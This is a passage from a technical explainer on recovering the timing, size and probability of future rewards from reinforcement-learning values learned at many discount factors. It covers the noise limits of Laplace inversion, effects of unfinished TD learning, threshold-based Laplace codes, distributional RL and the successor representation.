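Masset and colleagues apply the regularized decoder to recordings of dopamine neurons and add two steps at the end. They set every negative entry of the recovered profile to zero, then divide the remaining entries by their sum, which makes the output a probability distribution over the time of the reward.

These steps assume that no expected reward is negative and that exactly one reward is coming. Both assumptions hold in the mouse experiment, where each odour signals one drop of water after a set delay. When they hold, the steps remove spurious negative values and correct for the overall shrinkage that the penalty causes, but they don't undo the blur. In the example, the regularized profile (−0.01, 1.22, 1.74) becomes (0, 0.41, 0.59), while the true shares of the reward are (0, 0.33, 0.67).

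When the assumptions are false, the output can mislead badly. The profiles (0, 1, 2) and (0, 10, 20) both become (0, 0.33, 0.67), which loses the size of the rewards, although separating size from timing was one reason for having a bank. The output is also the same whether an agent is certain to receive two rewards or will receive a single reward at one of two times. In the fork from Samiei and colleagues where a gain of 50 comes before a loss of 50, the profile (0, 50, −50) becomes (0, 1, 0), and the loss disappears. If an agent expects no reward, small errors in its values can still leave a few positive entries, which the division scales up into what looks like a confident prediction.

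Removing negative entries can also hide a failed inversion. When the observer assumed a last step that was too early, the decoder gave (0.63, −1.86, 4.2). If rewards in the task are never negative, the middle entry shows that something is wrong. Setting it to zero and rescaling the profile to sum to 1 gives (0.13, 0, 0.87), which looks sensible. It is safer to search only among non-negative profiles for the one that best fits the values. If even that profile fits poorly, the observer knows that an assumption has failed. Setting entries to zero after the inversion skips this check, because the resulting profile is never compared with the values.

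Tano and colleagues normalise differently. Their full agent learns a separate bank for each of many reward thresholds, and the decoder uses these banks to estimate the probability of each possible reward size at each future step. The probabilities at each step must add up to 1, because the agent will receive some reward there, even if it is zero. Scaling them to add up to 1 restores the strength of late rewards without assuming that only one reward is coming, though the late rewards stay blurred. An agent with a single bank can't make this correction, because it has only one expected reward for each step, and that could be any number.

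## How far do noise, few discounts and unfinished learning limit the readout?

An agent learns its values from limited experience, so they always contain some error, and inversion can turn a small error into a large one. The reward profile (0, 1, 2) has values 1.00, 1.68 and 2.52 at discounts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the agent learns 1.70 instead of 1.68, an error of about 1%, plain inversion gives roughly (−0.23, 1.7, 1.5). This readout shows a small loss at step 0, where the agent expects nothing, and puts the larger reward a step too early.

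### Why different futures have similar values

Recovering the timing of rewards from these values is an ill-conditioned problem because the weights on future rewards are decaying exponentials, which look alike. For example, one future might have a reward of 1 at step 10, and another might have two rewards of 0.5, one at step 9 and one at step 11. Their values at discount γ differ by γ⁹(1−γ)²/2, which is at most about 0.0027, at γ ≈ 0.82. If every value might be off by 0.003, the error could hide this difference at any discount.

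The timing of early rewards is much easier to read. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at step 1 differs in value by 0.125 from two rewards of 0.5 at steps 0 and 2. If the single reward is at step 20 and the other two are at steps 19 and 21, the difference is at most 0.0007 at any γ.

The singular values of the discount matrix measure the same thing for all patterns of reward at once. The smallest one in the three-discount example, 0.018, belongs to a pattern whose ups and downs nearly cancel in every value. Longer profiles allow more alternations, which cancel more completely, so the singular values keep falling fast. Masset and colleagues also point out that the matrix's columns for distant steps are nearly zero, because most discounts greatly shrink rewards that far away.

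### The resolution that noise allows

Reading a bank in continuous time means inverting a Laplace transform. Epstein and Schotland (2008) worked out how much detail survives when the measurements are noisy in *The Bad Truth about Laplace's Transform*, and they trace similar analyses back to 1959.

Their method breaks the profile into waves that are regular in the logarithm of the delay. A wave of frequency ω goes from a peak to the next trough when the delay grows by a factor of e^(π/ω). The transform multiplies the strength of this wave by √(π / cosh πω), which is close to √(2π) · e^(−πω/2) for all but the lowest frequencies, so raising ω by 1 cuts the multiplier to about a fifth.

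Inversion has to divide by that shrinking number, and it divides the errors along with the signal. Suppose the values have errors of size ε and an observer will accept errors of size η in the profile. The highest usable frequency is then about

ω_max = (2/π) ln( √(2π) · η / ε )

Two delays can be told apart if the longer is at least e^(π/ω_max) times the shorter. With η = 0.1, the formula gives these limits:

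| Error in the values | Highest usable frequency | Smallest ratio of delays that can be told apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.000001 | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.0000000001 | 13.8 | 1.26 |

With errors of 0.001, a reward at step 10 blurs into one at step 20. The last row is Epstein and Schotland's own example, with data accurate to ten digits. They put ω_max at about 24 and the resolution near a delay of 1 at about 0.1, but their formula gives 13.8 and about 0.23, so the resolution is coarser than they state.

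Because ω_max grows only logarithmically as the error shrinks, each further correct digit adds only about 1.5 to it. If the errors at different discounts are independent, an observer could reduce them by averaging over a larger bank, but four times as many discounts only halve the error. Starting from an error of 0.001, that improves the ratio from 2.4 to 2.2.

These figures are rough and apply when the observer knows nothing about the profile beforehand. They are still a useful check on any readout that shows two sharp peaks at steps 20 and 25, because separating those delays without further assumptions would require values accurate to about ten digits.

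### Why late rewards come out smaller and wider

Regularization reduces the noise, but it makes late rewards appear lower and wider in the profile. Part of the lost height comes from the widening. If a reward of 1 at step 20 comes back as a bump twice as wide as the same reward at step 10, the bump will be only half as high, even if its entries still add up to 1. Comparing peaks therefore underrates the later reward. Summing the entries under each bump corrects for the widening, but regularization also removes some of the total, which summing can't restore. Tano and colleagues warn that an agent with a single bank has to allow for these distortions when it uses the profile.

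The distortions are predictable because the regularized decoder is linear. An observer can calculate the exact values for a reward of 1 at step 20 and pass them through the decoder. Repeating this for every delay shows how wide a bump to expect from a single reward at a definite time. A wider bump in the agent's own profile suggests that the reward's timing is uncertain or that there are several rewards.

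Tano and colleagues call this kind of blur scale-invariant because a reward's weight depends only on the product of its delay and the rate s = −ln γ. Doubling every delay and halving every rate therefore leaves the weights unchanged. The discounted value of a reward at step 20 differs from that of two halves at steps 18 and 22 by at most 0.0027, the same maximum as for a reward at step 10 and two halves at steps 9 and 11. The difference is largest at a discount of 0.82 for the shorter delays and 0.90 for the longer ones, but a 10% shift in delay is equally hard to see in both cases.

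A value at a single discount factor lacks this property. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* gives the example of a cue followed by reward A and, after twice the delay, reward B. At γ = 0.9, $1.20 for B is worth more than $1 for A if the delays are 1 and 2. If they are 100 and 200, even $30,000 for B is worth less than $1 for A. So changing the unit of time can reverse the preference. Constant relative precision is a sensible default for an agent in an unfamiliar environment, where its builder may not know which delays will matter. But a bank of discount factors has a shortest and a longest horizon, and the relative precision is roughly constant only between them.

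### How many discounts, and how far apart

The same analysis suggests how many discounts are worth having. Epstein and Schotland prove that if a function has no detail above a frequency ω_max, its samples determine it when each sample point is less than e^(π/ω_max) times the one before. If noise has hidden everything above ω_max, discounts spaced more closely than this add no new detail, though they help average out errors.

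With errors of 0.001, neighbouring horizons can therefore differ by a factor of up to 2.4. Samiei and colleagues double the horizon at each step, which is within that limit. Covering horizons from 2 to 512 steps takes about 8 discounts at that accuracy, and about 26 with values accurate to ten digits. Epstein and Schotland mention the small number of terms as the upside of their result. But the theorem assumes that the samples continue indefinitely in both directions, so a real bank needs some discounts with horizons outside the range of delays of interest.

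This argument supports spacing the discounts evenly on a logarithmic scale of horizons, as in *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time*. The spacing that worked best for Tano and colleagues was instead even in 1/ln γ, which lengthens the horizon by about the same number of time steps from one discount to the next.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Tano and colleagues' examples cover only about the next ten steps, and ten evenly spaced horizons leave no large gaps over that range. Compared with logarithmic spacing, even spacing also puts more discounts at long horizons, where regularization does the most damage. But ten evenly spaced horizons from 1 to 512 would start at 1, 58 and 115, with nothing to resolve the steps in between, so logarithmic spacing is safer for a wide range.

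### What extra assumptions buy

An observer who knows something about the task can do much better than these limits. In the example with the middle value at 1.70, plain inversion gave (−0.23, 1.7, 1.5), which an observer can rule out if they know that rewards are never negative. The non-negative profile that best fits the three values is (0, 1.03, 1.97), which almost exactly matches the true profile.

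However, whether assuming non-negativity helps depends on the direction of the error. If the middle value is 1.66 instead of 1.70, plain inversion gives (0.23, 0.30, 2.50). No entry is negative, so the assumption does not correct the profile. Non-negativity helps most when the true profile is zero at many steps, because errors can then push many entries below zero.

A stronger assumption is that rewards are sparse, meaning they come at only a few steps. If there is just one reward, two values are enough to find its delay and size. The reward of 2.32 after 10 steps has a value of 0.809 at discount 0.9 and 0.0023 at discount 0.5. Adding an error of 0.001 to the second value increases it by 44%, but the formula for a single reward still gives a delay of 9.4 steps and a size of 2.17. Without assuming sparsity, an error of the same size would blur the delay by a factor of 2.4.

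Assuming that rewards are sparse can also lead to the wrong answer. Suppose the middle value is 1.66 and the observer looks for the best fit with at most two rewards. The result is (0.33, 0, 2.71), which has rewards at steps 0 and 2, while the true rewards are at steps 1 and 2. The observer is right that there are at most two rewards, but because of the noise, the best fit puts the first one at the wrong step.

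### Errors that the whole bank shares

So far, each error has affected only one value. Errors from limited experience usually affect many values at once, because the same experience trains every value in the bank. Suppose that room C in the corridor gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability, so its average reward is still 10. The agent walks down the corridor ten times, receives 20 in room C on six of the walks, and estimates each value by averaging the returns. Its average reward in room C was 12, so its values for room A are 2 + 12γ² instead of 2 + 10γ².

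At γ = 0.9, that makes the value 11.72 instead of 10.1. This error is 80 times as large as the 0.02 that distorted the profile (0, 1, 2), yet the inversion returns (2, 0, 12), which is exactly what the agent has experienced. Inversion doesn't magnify the errors here because a small change in the profile accounts for them at every discount. It does magnify errors that no small change in the profile could produce, such as those from noisy recordings or from learners that started with different random weights.

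Unfinished learning can also produce errors of the harmless kind. Suppose the agent walks down a fixed chain of states N times, with a single reward R that lies k steps after the first state. Every value estimate starts at zero, and every learner uses the same step size α. The true value of the first state is γᵏR. After N walks, a learner's estimate of it is cₖ(N) · γᵏR, where cₖ(N) is the fraction learned so far.

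In each walk, the TD update keeps 1−α of the old guess and adds α times γ times the guess for the next state. The next state is k−1 steps from the reward, so its guess is cₖ₋₁ · γᵏ⁻¹R, and multiplying by γ turns this into cₖ₋₁ · γᵏR. Every term now contains γᵏR, which cancels:

cₖ(N) = (1−α) · cₖ(N−1) + α · cₖ₋₁(N−1)

For the state where the reward arrives (k = 0), the last term is α and the equation no longer contains the discount factor. The fraction learned is therefore the same at every discount.

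The equation also describes a series of independent trials that each succeed with probability α. There are two ways to have at least k+1 successes after N trials. Either the last trial fails and there were already k+1, or it succeeds and there were already at least k. So cₖ(N) is the probability of at least k+1 successes in N trials. With α = 0.1, the fractions are:

| Delay k | Fraction learned after 20 walks | After 100 walks |
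|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 10 | less than 0.000001 | 0.42 |

A reward at delay k is about half learned once the average number of successes, αN, reaches k+1, where α is the step size and N is the number of walks. For a delay of 10 and a step size of 0.1, that takes about 110 walks.

The fraction is the same at every discount, so it cancels from the ratio of two values, as the size of the reward does. The ratio therefore gives the right delay as soon as the values are nonzero. The estimated size of the reward is cₖ(N) · R, which is too small, especially for distant rewards.

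With several rewards, this can reverse their order by size. In the original corridor, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the guess for room A after three walks was 2.76, made up of 7/8 of the first reward and 1/8 of the discounted last reward. Inverting the whole bank at that point gives (1.75, 0, 1.25), while the true profile is (2, 0, 10). The readout has both times right but shows the later reward as smaller, when it is five times as large. Noise makes this worse. After 20 walks at α = 0.1, a reward of 1 at delay 5 adds less than 0.007 to the value at γ = 0.9, so even a small independent error can hide it.

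### A theorem and two simulations

Masset and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. For a fixed sequence of states, they write the learned value at any point during learning as a sum over delays. Each term is γ to the power of the delay, times a number that depends on the step size, the number of walks and the rewards received so far, but not on γ. Inverting the bank returns these numbers. They are non-zero exactly at the delays where a reward comes, so the timing can be read before learning is complete.

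The proof allows rewards to vary in size, but they must be positive and always come at the same steps. If some were negative, past gains and losses at one delay could cancel, and the readout would miss that delay. The learners must also have the same step size and similar starting guesses. Recovering the timing in full formally requires infinitely many discounts, so a real bank of learners still has the resolution limits described above.

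Masset and colleagues tested the idea with the simulated track and trained decoder they had used to tell a reward's size from its time. This time the reward was always 1, while its delay and the number of walks varied between episodes. If learning were complete, one discount would be enough, because the value would depend only on the delay. When learning is unfinished, the value also depends on the number of walks, so an agent with one discount can confuse a near reward after few walks with a far reward after many. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, a reward 2 steps away after 35 walks and a reward 5 steps away after 100 walks both have a learned value of 0.56. At γ = 0.5, the two values differ, at 0.17 and 0.03. Agents with several discounts could report the reward's time despite incomplete learning, whereas agents with a single discount confused a short delay with more experience.

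A second simulation has two branches of different lengths, each between 5 and 15 steps. The agent walks each branch between 1 and 99 times, and the decoder must identify the shorter one. An agent with one discount can mistake the branch it has walked more often for the shorter one. With several discounts, the decoder can estimate the distance however unevenly the agent has walked the two branches.

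Masset and colleagues describe drawing the step size once per episode. If all the learners in an episode share that draw, the randomness multiplies all the values of a single reward by the same factor and leaves their ratios intact. These simulations would then be good evidence that a reward's timing can still be read before learning is finished, but they would provide little evidence about the effect of errors that differ from one discount to the next.

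### Where the result breaks down

Deep networks rarely meet all the conditions. Unequal step sizes cause the most obvious errors. Suppose a reward of 1 lies 5 steps away and the agent has made 20 walks, with a step size of 0.1 for the learner at γ = 0.9 and 0.2 for the one at γ = 0.5. The fractions learned are now 0.01 and 0.20, so they no longer cancel, and the formula for a single reward gives a delay of 0.1 steps. Swapping the step sizes gives 9.9. Many networks train with optimizers that adjust each weight's step size separately, so the learners in a bank can progress at different speeds even if the programmer gave them the same setting.

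The agent's starting value guesses can also distort the readout. If every guess on a long chain starts at 1, at every discount, then after 20 walks at α = 0.1 the remnants of those guesses appear as false rewards of 0.12, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.19 at delays 0 to 3. These fade with further training, but until then an observer could mistake them for rewards the agent really expects. A network with random starting weights adds a different error at each discount, which inversion can magnify.

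When the timing of a reward is random, unfinished learning distorts the probabilities. If a reward is equally likely to come after 2 steps or after 5, the profile has equal entries at both delays once learning is finished. Early in training, the entry at 2 is much larger because the agent learns about nearer rewards first. Rescaling the profile to add up to 1 would then make a reward after 2 steps look nearly certain.

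Shared weights can put rewards at the wrong delay. In a table, updating the value for room B doesn't change the value for room A, but a network that represents the two rooms similarly will change both. The reward of 10 is one step away from B and two steps away from A, so part of it may show up one step away in the profile for A. More walks down the corridor won't necessarily remove this error, which lasts as long as the network doesn't distinguish the two rooms.

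## Can the readout separate a reward's size from its probability?

A bank of values can't separate a reward's size from its probability, however many discounts it has. Suppose an agent is certain to receive a reward of 1 after 2 steps, so its value at discount γ is γ². If it instead has an even chance of receiving 2 or nothing at that step, its value is 0.5 × 2γ², which is also γ². Inversion recovers only the average reward at each delay, so even exact values at every discount between 0 and 1 would be the same in both cases. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes a similar limit in dopamine neurons, whose responses to a cue don't distinguish a reward's probability from its size if the expected value is the same.

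In an example from Tano and colleagues, the agent receives four rewards in a row, at steps 0 to 3, and each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The first two are +2 or −2, and the last two are +1 or −1. The average reward is zero at every step, so the value is zero at every discount factor, just as it would be in a state that never leads to reward.

### A bank for each threshold

The remedy that Tano and colleagues propose is to learn about something other than the reward itself. One picks a threshold θ and replaces the reward r in the TD update with a signal f(r), which is 1 if r is greater than θ and 0 otherwise:

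V(s) ← V(s) + α [ f(r) + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The average of a signal that is always 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1. The value therefore settles at

V(γ) = P(r₀ > θ) + γ P(r₁ > θ) + γ² P(r₂ > θ) + …

This is the same power series as before, with probabilities in place of average rewards. Learning it at many discounts gives a bank for that threshold, and inverting the bank gives the probability that the reward at each step exceeds θ. The agent does this for a whole range of thresholds. Subtracting the results for two neighbouring thresholds gives the probability that the reward falls between them:

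P(θ₁ < rₜ ≤ θ₂) = P(rₜ > θ₁) − P(rₜ > θ₂)

Thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 are enough to separate a sure reward of 1 from a 50% chance of a reward of 2. At γ = 0.9, the sure reward has a value of 0.81 at the lower threshold and 0 at the higher one, while the gamble has a value of 0.405 at both. Tano and colleagues call the full set of values, over all thresholds and discounts, the Laplace code.

In the example with gains and losses, six thresholds recover the whole picture, assuming that the episode ends after step 3:

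| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it at steps 0 and 1 | Chance at steps 2 and 3 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.49 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.72 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between the thresholds −2.5 and −1.5, the chance drops by 0.5 at steps 0 and 1 and doesn't change at steps 2 and 3. So a reward of −2 has probability 0.5 at each of the first two steps and never comes later. The other rows give the remaining sizes in the same way.

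The thresholds must be close enough together to separate the possible rewards. If rewards of 1 and 1.4 fall between the same two neighbouring thresholds, the readout gives only their combined probability. Every learner in a bank must also use the same threshold. This is easy to arrange in a program, but a conference reviewer of the paper by Tano and colleagues asked what would keep the thresholds consistent across a population of neurons.

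Inversion magnifies errors separately for each threshold, so the recovered numbers may not be valid probabilities. For example, the chance that a reward exceeds 1.5 can't be higher than the chance that it exceeds 0.5, so a readout with a higher probability for 1.5 must contain errors.

The signal doesn't have to be a sharp threshold. Tano and colleagues mostly use smooth S-shaped curves, which blur the recovered sizes slightly. They point out that for any function f, the method recovers the average of f(r) at each step. One extra bank for r² would therefore be enough to show that the reward is uncertain. For example, a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 2 have the same average, but the average squared reward is 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

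### Recomputing value from the map

As with an ordinary bank, the agent can use the recovered map to recompute its value for a new discount γ̃ or a shorter task. The sum now runs over reward sizes as well as steps:

V(γ̃) = Σₜ γ̃ᵗ Σᵣ r · P(rₜ = r)

For example, suppose the agent has an even chance of getting a reward of 0.6 immediately or 1 after 5 steps. Its value is 0.595 at γ̃ = 0.9 and 0.316 at γ̃ = 0.5. If the task ends before step 5, its value is 0.3 at either discount.

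When γ̃ is already one of the learned discounts, no inversion is necessary. Lemma 3.1 of Tano and colleagues states that, with very closely spaced thresholds, the ordinary value is

V(γ̃) = Σₕ θₕ · (Vₕ₋₁ − Vₕ)

where Vₕ is the value at γ̃ for threshold θₕ. With the wide gaps in the table, one can multiply each difference by the reward size that lies in the gap. The last column then gives 2 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.77 − 1 × 0.77 − 2 × 0.95 = 0, as it should.

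These calculations use only the average reward at each step. The probabilities matter when the agent starts to value the rewards differently. In the example with gains and losses, if losses stopped counting, the value at a discount factor of 0.9 would rise from 0 to 2.67. The agent could calculate this new value immediately from the probabilities, but not from average rewards that are all zero.

### Rewards at different times

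The map gives the probabilities at each step separately, so it doesn't show which rewards occur together. In the same example, a single coin toss might decide all four signs, making the undiscounted total either +6 or −6. Or the second reward might always cancel the first and the fourth always cancel the third, making the total always 0. Both cases have the same probabilities at each step and the same values in the Laplace code. An agent meant to avoid a large overall loss would need to know which case it is in.

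This problem disappears if each episode has exactly one reward, which comes as the episode ends. The possible outcomes then exclude one another, so their probabilities can simply be added. A reward of size v/γ̃ᵗ at step t contributes v to the discounted total, so for any v other than zero,

P(total = v) = Σₜ P(rₜ = v/γ̃ᵗ)

This is Lemma 3.2, which also requires every episode to end within the number of steps that the readout covers. Tano and colleagues list chess, Go and finding a single goal in a maze among the tasks that fit the condition. At γ̃ = 1 the agent doesn't need to invert anything, because the difference between the undiscounted values for neighbouring thresholds is already the probability of a total between them. Tano and colleagues tested this on a small maze where the agent moved at random until it reached an exit with a random reward. The code recovered the correct distribution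 of totals from every square.

For tasks with several rewards, they add a memory to each learner. A learner with memory length n waits n steps before it updates a state. It then adds up the rewards since that state,

R = rₜ + γ̃ rₜ₊₁ + … + γ̃ⁿ rₜ₊ₙ

and applies the threshold to the sum R instead of to a single reward. The rest of the method is unchanged. Inverting across discounts now gives the distribution of the sum of n + 1 consecutive rewards, starting at each future step. With n = 3 and γ̃ = 1, the sum starting at step 0 covers all four gains and losses, and the readout shows either +6 and −6 or a certain 0.

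With enough memory to reach the end of the episode, the learner only records totals it has already seen. A learner with γ = 0 and a long memory does the same without inversion. The memory also fixes γ̃ in advance. The agent can adapt to a shorter task by reading from learners with a smaller n, but it can't change the discount inside the sums. Tano and colleagues sketch a version that could, but leave how to compute it efficiently to future work.

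With N discounts, N thresholds and N memory lengths, the code needs on the order of N³ learners, compared with N for a code that learns only the distribution of the total. The simulations by Tano and colleagues used 300 discounts, and a reviewer calculated that adding 20 thresholds and 100 memory lengths would require about 600,000 learners. Leaving out the memory reduces that to 6,000, and using 8 discounts instead of 300 would reduce it further to 160. Eight is about as many discounts as can be justified for horizons from 2 to 512 steps when the values have errors of 0.001. The reviewers also noted that the tests covered only small examples and only agents with a fixed policy.

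### Learning the distribution of the total instead

Distributional reinforcement learning, as *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) defines it, predicts the whole probability distribution of the discounted return, where ordinary methods predict only its average. This lets an agent take risk into account, for instance by avoiding actions with a high chance of a low return. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that the brain does something similar, and Tano and colleagues offer the Laplace code as an alternative. (Later dopamine recordings tested for a joint map of reward time and size.)

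A return distribution at one discount loses the timing of rewards for the same reason a single value does. Tano and colleagues show this with an agent that has an even chance of receiving r₁ immediately or r₂ after T steps. Its return is either r₁ or γ̃ᵀr₂. The distribution stays the same if the later reward comes one step sooner but shrinks to γ̃r₂. In their simulation, r₁ is 0.6, r₂ is 1 and T is 5. At γ̃ = 0.9, the two possible returns would be 0.60 and 0.59, so the agent would seem to face almost no uncertainty, although the reward might come now or in five steps. The Laplace code instead shows two rewards of different sizes at different times.

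But a return distribution does include the effect of rewards that come together, which the Laplace code without memory misses:

| Two futures to tell apart | Ordinary bank | Laplace code without memory | Return distribution at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 1, or an even chance of 2, at the same step | Same | Different | Different |
| A sure 1 after 2 steps, or a sure 2.32 after 10 | Different | Different | Almost the same |
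| Gains and losses that share a sign, or that cancel in pairs | Same | Same | Different |

Putting the threshold on the total instead of on each reward, to get the return distribution with less computation, would make the threshold change from one step to the next. For example, if the next reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, the total exceeds 2 only if the return from the next state exceeds (2 − 1)/0.9, or about 1.11. A learner for the threshold 2 therefore needs an estimate for the threshold 1.11, which in turn needs an estimate for another threshold. A threshold on each reward stays fixed, so each learner can update from its own estimate alone.

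*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a general version of this for finite sets of statistics that are each the average of some function of the return. The only such sets that can be updated exactly using only their own values are equivalent to the moments (the average return, the average squared return and so on). Quantiles can't be updated exactly this way either, and *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) shows that adding other statistics doesn't change that.

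Tano and colleagues give a small example in which learning a quantile fails. From the starting state, the agent goes left or right with equal probability. Left always gives 1, and right gives 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the agent gets 1 three quarters of the time. The 0.6 quantile, the lowest value that the return stays at or below at least 60% of the time, should therefore be 1. But a learner that tracks only this quantile learns 1 for the left and 2 for the right. At the starting state it receives each of these values half of the time, so it settles on 2. A learner that instead tracks the probability of a return above 1.5 learns 0 for the left and 0.5 for the right. The average of these, 0.25, is the correct probability of getting 2.

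Dabney and colleagues' model avoids the error by constructing a full distribution before each update that fits all the learners' current estimates for the next state, then drawing a sample from it. Tano and colleagues object that every neuron would then need information from all the others. Their own method needs an inversion that combines many learners to read the result, but not to learn it.

### Returns at several discounts together

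An agent could in principle recover both the timing of rewards and the connections between them if it learned the joint distribution of its returns at many discounts. In any single run, these returns are the discount matrix L times the rewards the agent receives. With as many discounts as steps, L has an inverse, so each set of returns corresponds to one sequence of rewards. The joint distribution therefore determines the probability of every sequence. Inverting L would still magnify errors, but they would now appear in each recovered sequence.

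Learning such a distribution is harder than learning a bank. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) gave the first practical algorithms that provably converge to the joint distribution of several returns. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) extends the theory to returns with different discounts. It represents each distribution as a set of points and compares two sets by projecting them onto lines. Averaging over random lines guarantees convergence if all the returns share one discount. If the discounts differ, the paper guarantees convergence only when the comparison uses just the line along which the two sets differ most.

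That choice causes problems in ordinary TD learning, where each update uses a single sampled next state. The line that looks most different depends on the sample, which biases the update. Debes and Tuytelaars tested these versions on a simple chain of states and found that they learned much less accurate distributions. Debes and Tuytelaars leave open whether any practical method can keep the guarantee for different discounts and also learn reliably from single samples.

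## How can the same method show when an agent will reach a state?

A reward profile shows when an agent expects reward, but not where the agent expects to be at the time. TD learning can predict that too, because it works for any signal. Suppose the signal is 1 each time the agent acts in a chosen target state g, and 0 otherwise. The value of a state s is then the expected number of visits to g, with a visit k steps ahead counting as γᵏ. A table of these values for every pair of states is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993.

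M_γ(s, g) denotes one entry of the table. In the corridor, an agent in room A is in A now, in B after one step and in C after two. At γ = 0.9, its entries for A, B and C are therefore 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

### Visits as a power series

Let P be the matrix whose entry for s and s′ is the probability that an agent in s, following its policy, moves to s′ next. Multiplying P by itself k times gives Pᵏ, which holds the probabilities of being in each state after k steps. Weighting each power by its discount and adding them up gives

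M_γ = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

The identity matrix I counts the agent's starting state. Multiplying the series by I − γP cancels every term except I, which confirms the formula on the right.

A single entry is then

M_γ(s, g) = p₀ + p₁γ + p₂γ² + p₃γ³ + …

where p_k is the probability that the agent is in g after k steps. This has the same form as the power series for reward, so inverting it across discounts gives the probability of being in g at each future step. The rewards don't come into it.

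The agent doesn't need to know P. Momennejad (2024), in *Memory and Planning in Brains and Machines*, gives the TD update, which changes a whole row of the table after each step:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α [ 1ₛ + γ M(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ]

Here 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for state s and zeros elsewhere. The agent stores a separate table for each discount, which takes more memory than a bank of values. With 100 states and eight discounts, it stores 80,000 numbers instead of 800.

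The agent can find the value of a state for any set of rewards by multiplying each entry in the state's row by the reward in the corresponding state and adding the results. For room A this is 1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1, as before. If the reward in C doubles, the value becomes 18.2, and the agent can compute this without learning anything more about the route. Tano and colleagues show that an agent can compute their Laplace code from successor representations in much the same way, by multiplying each entry by the probability that the reward in the corresponding state exceeds the threshold.

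The agent must be somewhere at every step, so the probabilities for all the states, including the exit, must add up to 1. An observer can use this total to check predicted visits, but has no such total when given only a reward profile. For example, after three walks down the corridor with a step size of 0.5 and a table that started at zero, the readout for room A gives a 1/8 chance of being in C after two steps and no chance of being anywhere else. The total is 7/8 too low because learning is unfinished, and rescaling the entries gives the correct probability of 1 for C. Where routes are random, this correction is only approximate, because the agent may have learned some routes better than others.

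### From visits to first arrival

The probability of being in g at step 5 includes runs in which the agent arrived earlier and stayed, or left and came back. To find out when it first gets there, let T be the number of steps until its first arrival from s. Before step T it makes no visits to g. At step T it is in g, and from then on it can expect M_γ(g, g) discounted visits. Counted from s, these lose a further factor of γᵀ. Averaging over all runs gives

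M_γ(s, g) = E[γᵀ] · M_γ(g, g)

The two factors separate because what happens after the agent reaches g doesn't depend on how long the trip took. This holds if the state includes everything that affects the agent's next move. Dividing gives

M_γ(s, g) / M_γ(g, g) = E[γᵀ] = f₀ + f₁γ + f₂γ² + …

where f_k is the probability that the agent first reaches g at step k. Runs that never reach g contribute nothing. The ratio is another power series, so inverting it gives the distribution of arrival times.

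Suppose that an agent in s moves to g with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Call the ratio q. After one step the agent has either arrived or is back where it started, so q = γ(0.5 + 0.5q), and

q = 0.5γ / (1 − 0.5γ)

At γ = 0.9 this is 0.45/0.55, or 0.818. What the agent does after reaching g changes the entries of M but not this value. If the agent stays in g for good, M(s, g) is 8.18 and M(g, g) is 10. If it always goes straight back to s, they are 3.10 and 3.79. The ratio M(s, g)/M(g, g) is 0.818 in both cases.

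| Step | First arrival in g | In g, if the agent stays there | In g, if the agent goes straight back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 0.3125 |

An observer can find the mean arrival time without the full inversion. The slope of E[γᵀ] with respect to γ is E[Tγᵀ⁻¹]. At γ = 1, this equals the mean of T if the agent is certain to arrive. In the example, the slope is 0.5/(1 − 0.5γ)², which is 2 at γ = 1.

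M can be infinite at γ = 1, so the observer uses a discount slightly below 1 and calculates (1 − q)/(1 − γ). This gives 1.82 steps at γ = 0.9 and 1.98 at γ = 0.99. The estimate is never too high, and it improves as γ approaches 1, but it also becomes more sensitive to errors in q. An error of 0.01 in q shifts the estimate by 0.1 steps at γ = 0.9 and by a whole step at γ = 0.99.

The shortcut fails badly if the agent might never arrive. Suppose that at each step it moves to g with probability 0.25, leaves through an exit with probability 0.25 and otherwise stays. Half of all runs reach g, after 2 steps on average. But at γ = 0.99 the ratio is 0.49, and the shortcut gives 51 steps. As γ approaches 1, the ratio approaches the probability of ever arriving, here 0.5. Dividing the ratio's slope at γ = 1, which is 1, by this probability gives the correct mean of 2 steps for the runs that arrive.

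### What one discount hides

At a single discount, an entry of the successor representation mixes how soon the agent will visit a state with how likely the visit is. Compare a state one step away that the agent enters in 39% of runs with a state ten steps away that it always enters. If it passes through each at most once, the entries are:

| γ | Near but rarely visited | Far but always visited |
|---|---|---|
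| 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

A long stay in a state also raises its entry. If the agent remains in the distant state once it gets there, the entry at γ = 0.9 rises to 3.5. A state that the agent passes through only once, even at the next step, can't have an entry above 0.9. Sorting states by the size of their entries therefore doesn't put them in the order the agent will reach them.

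The timing is hidden in a single entry, though not in the whole table. Rearranging the formula for M gives

P = (I − M_γ⁻¹) / γ

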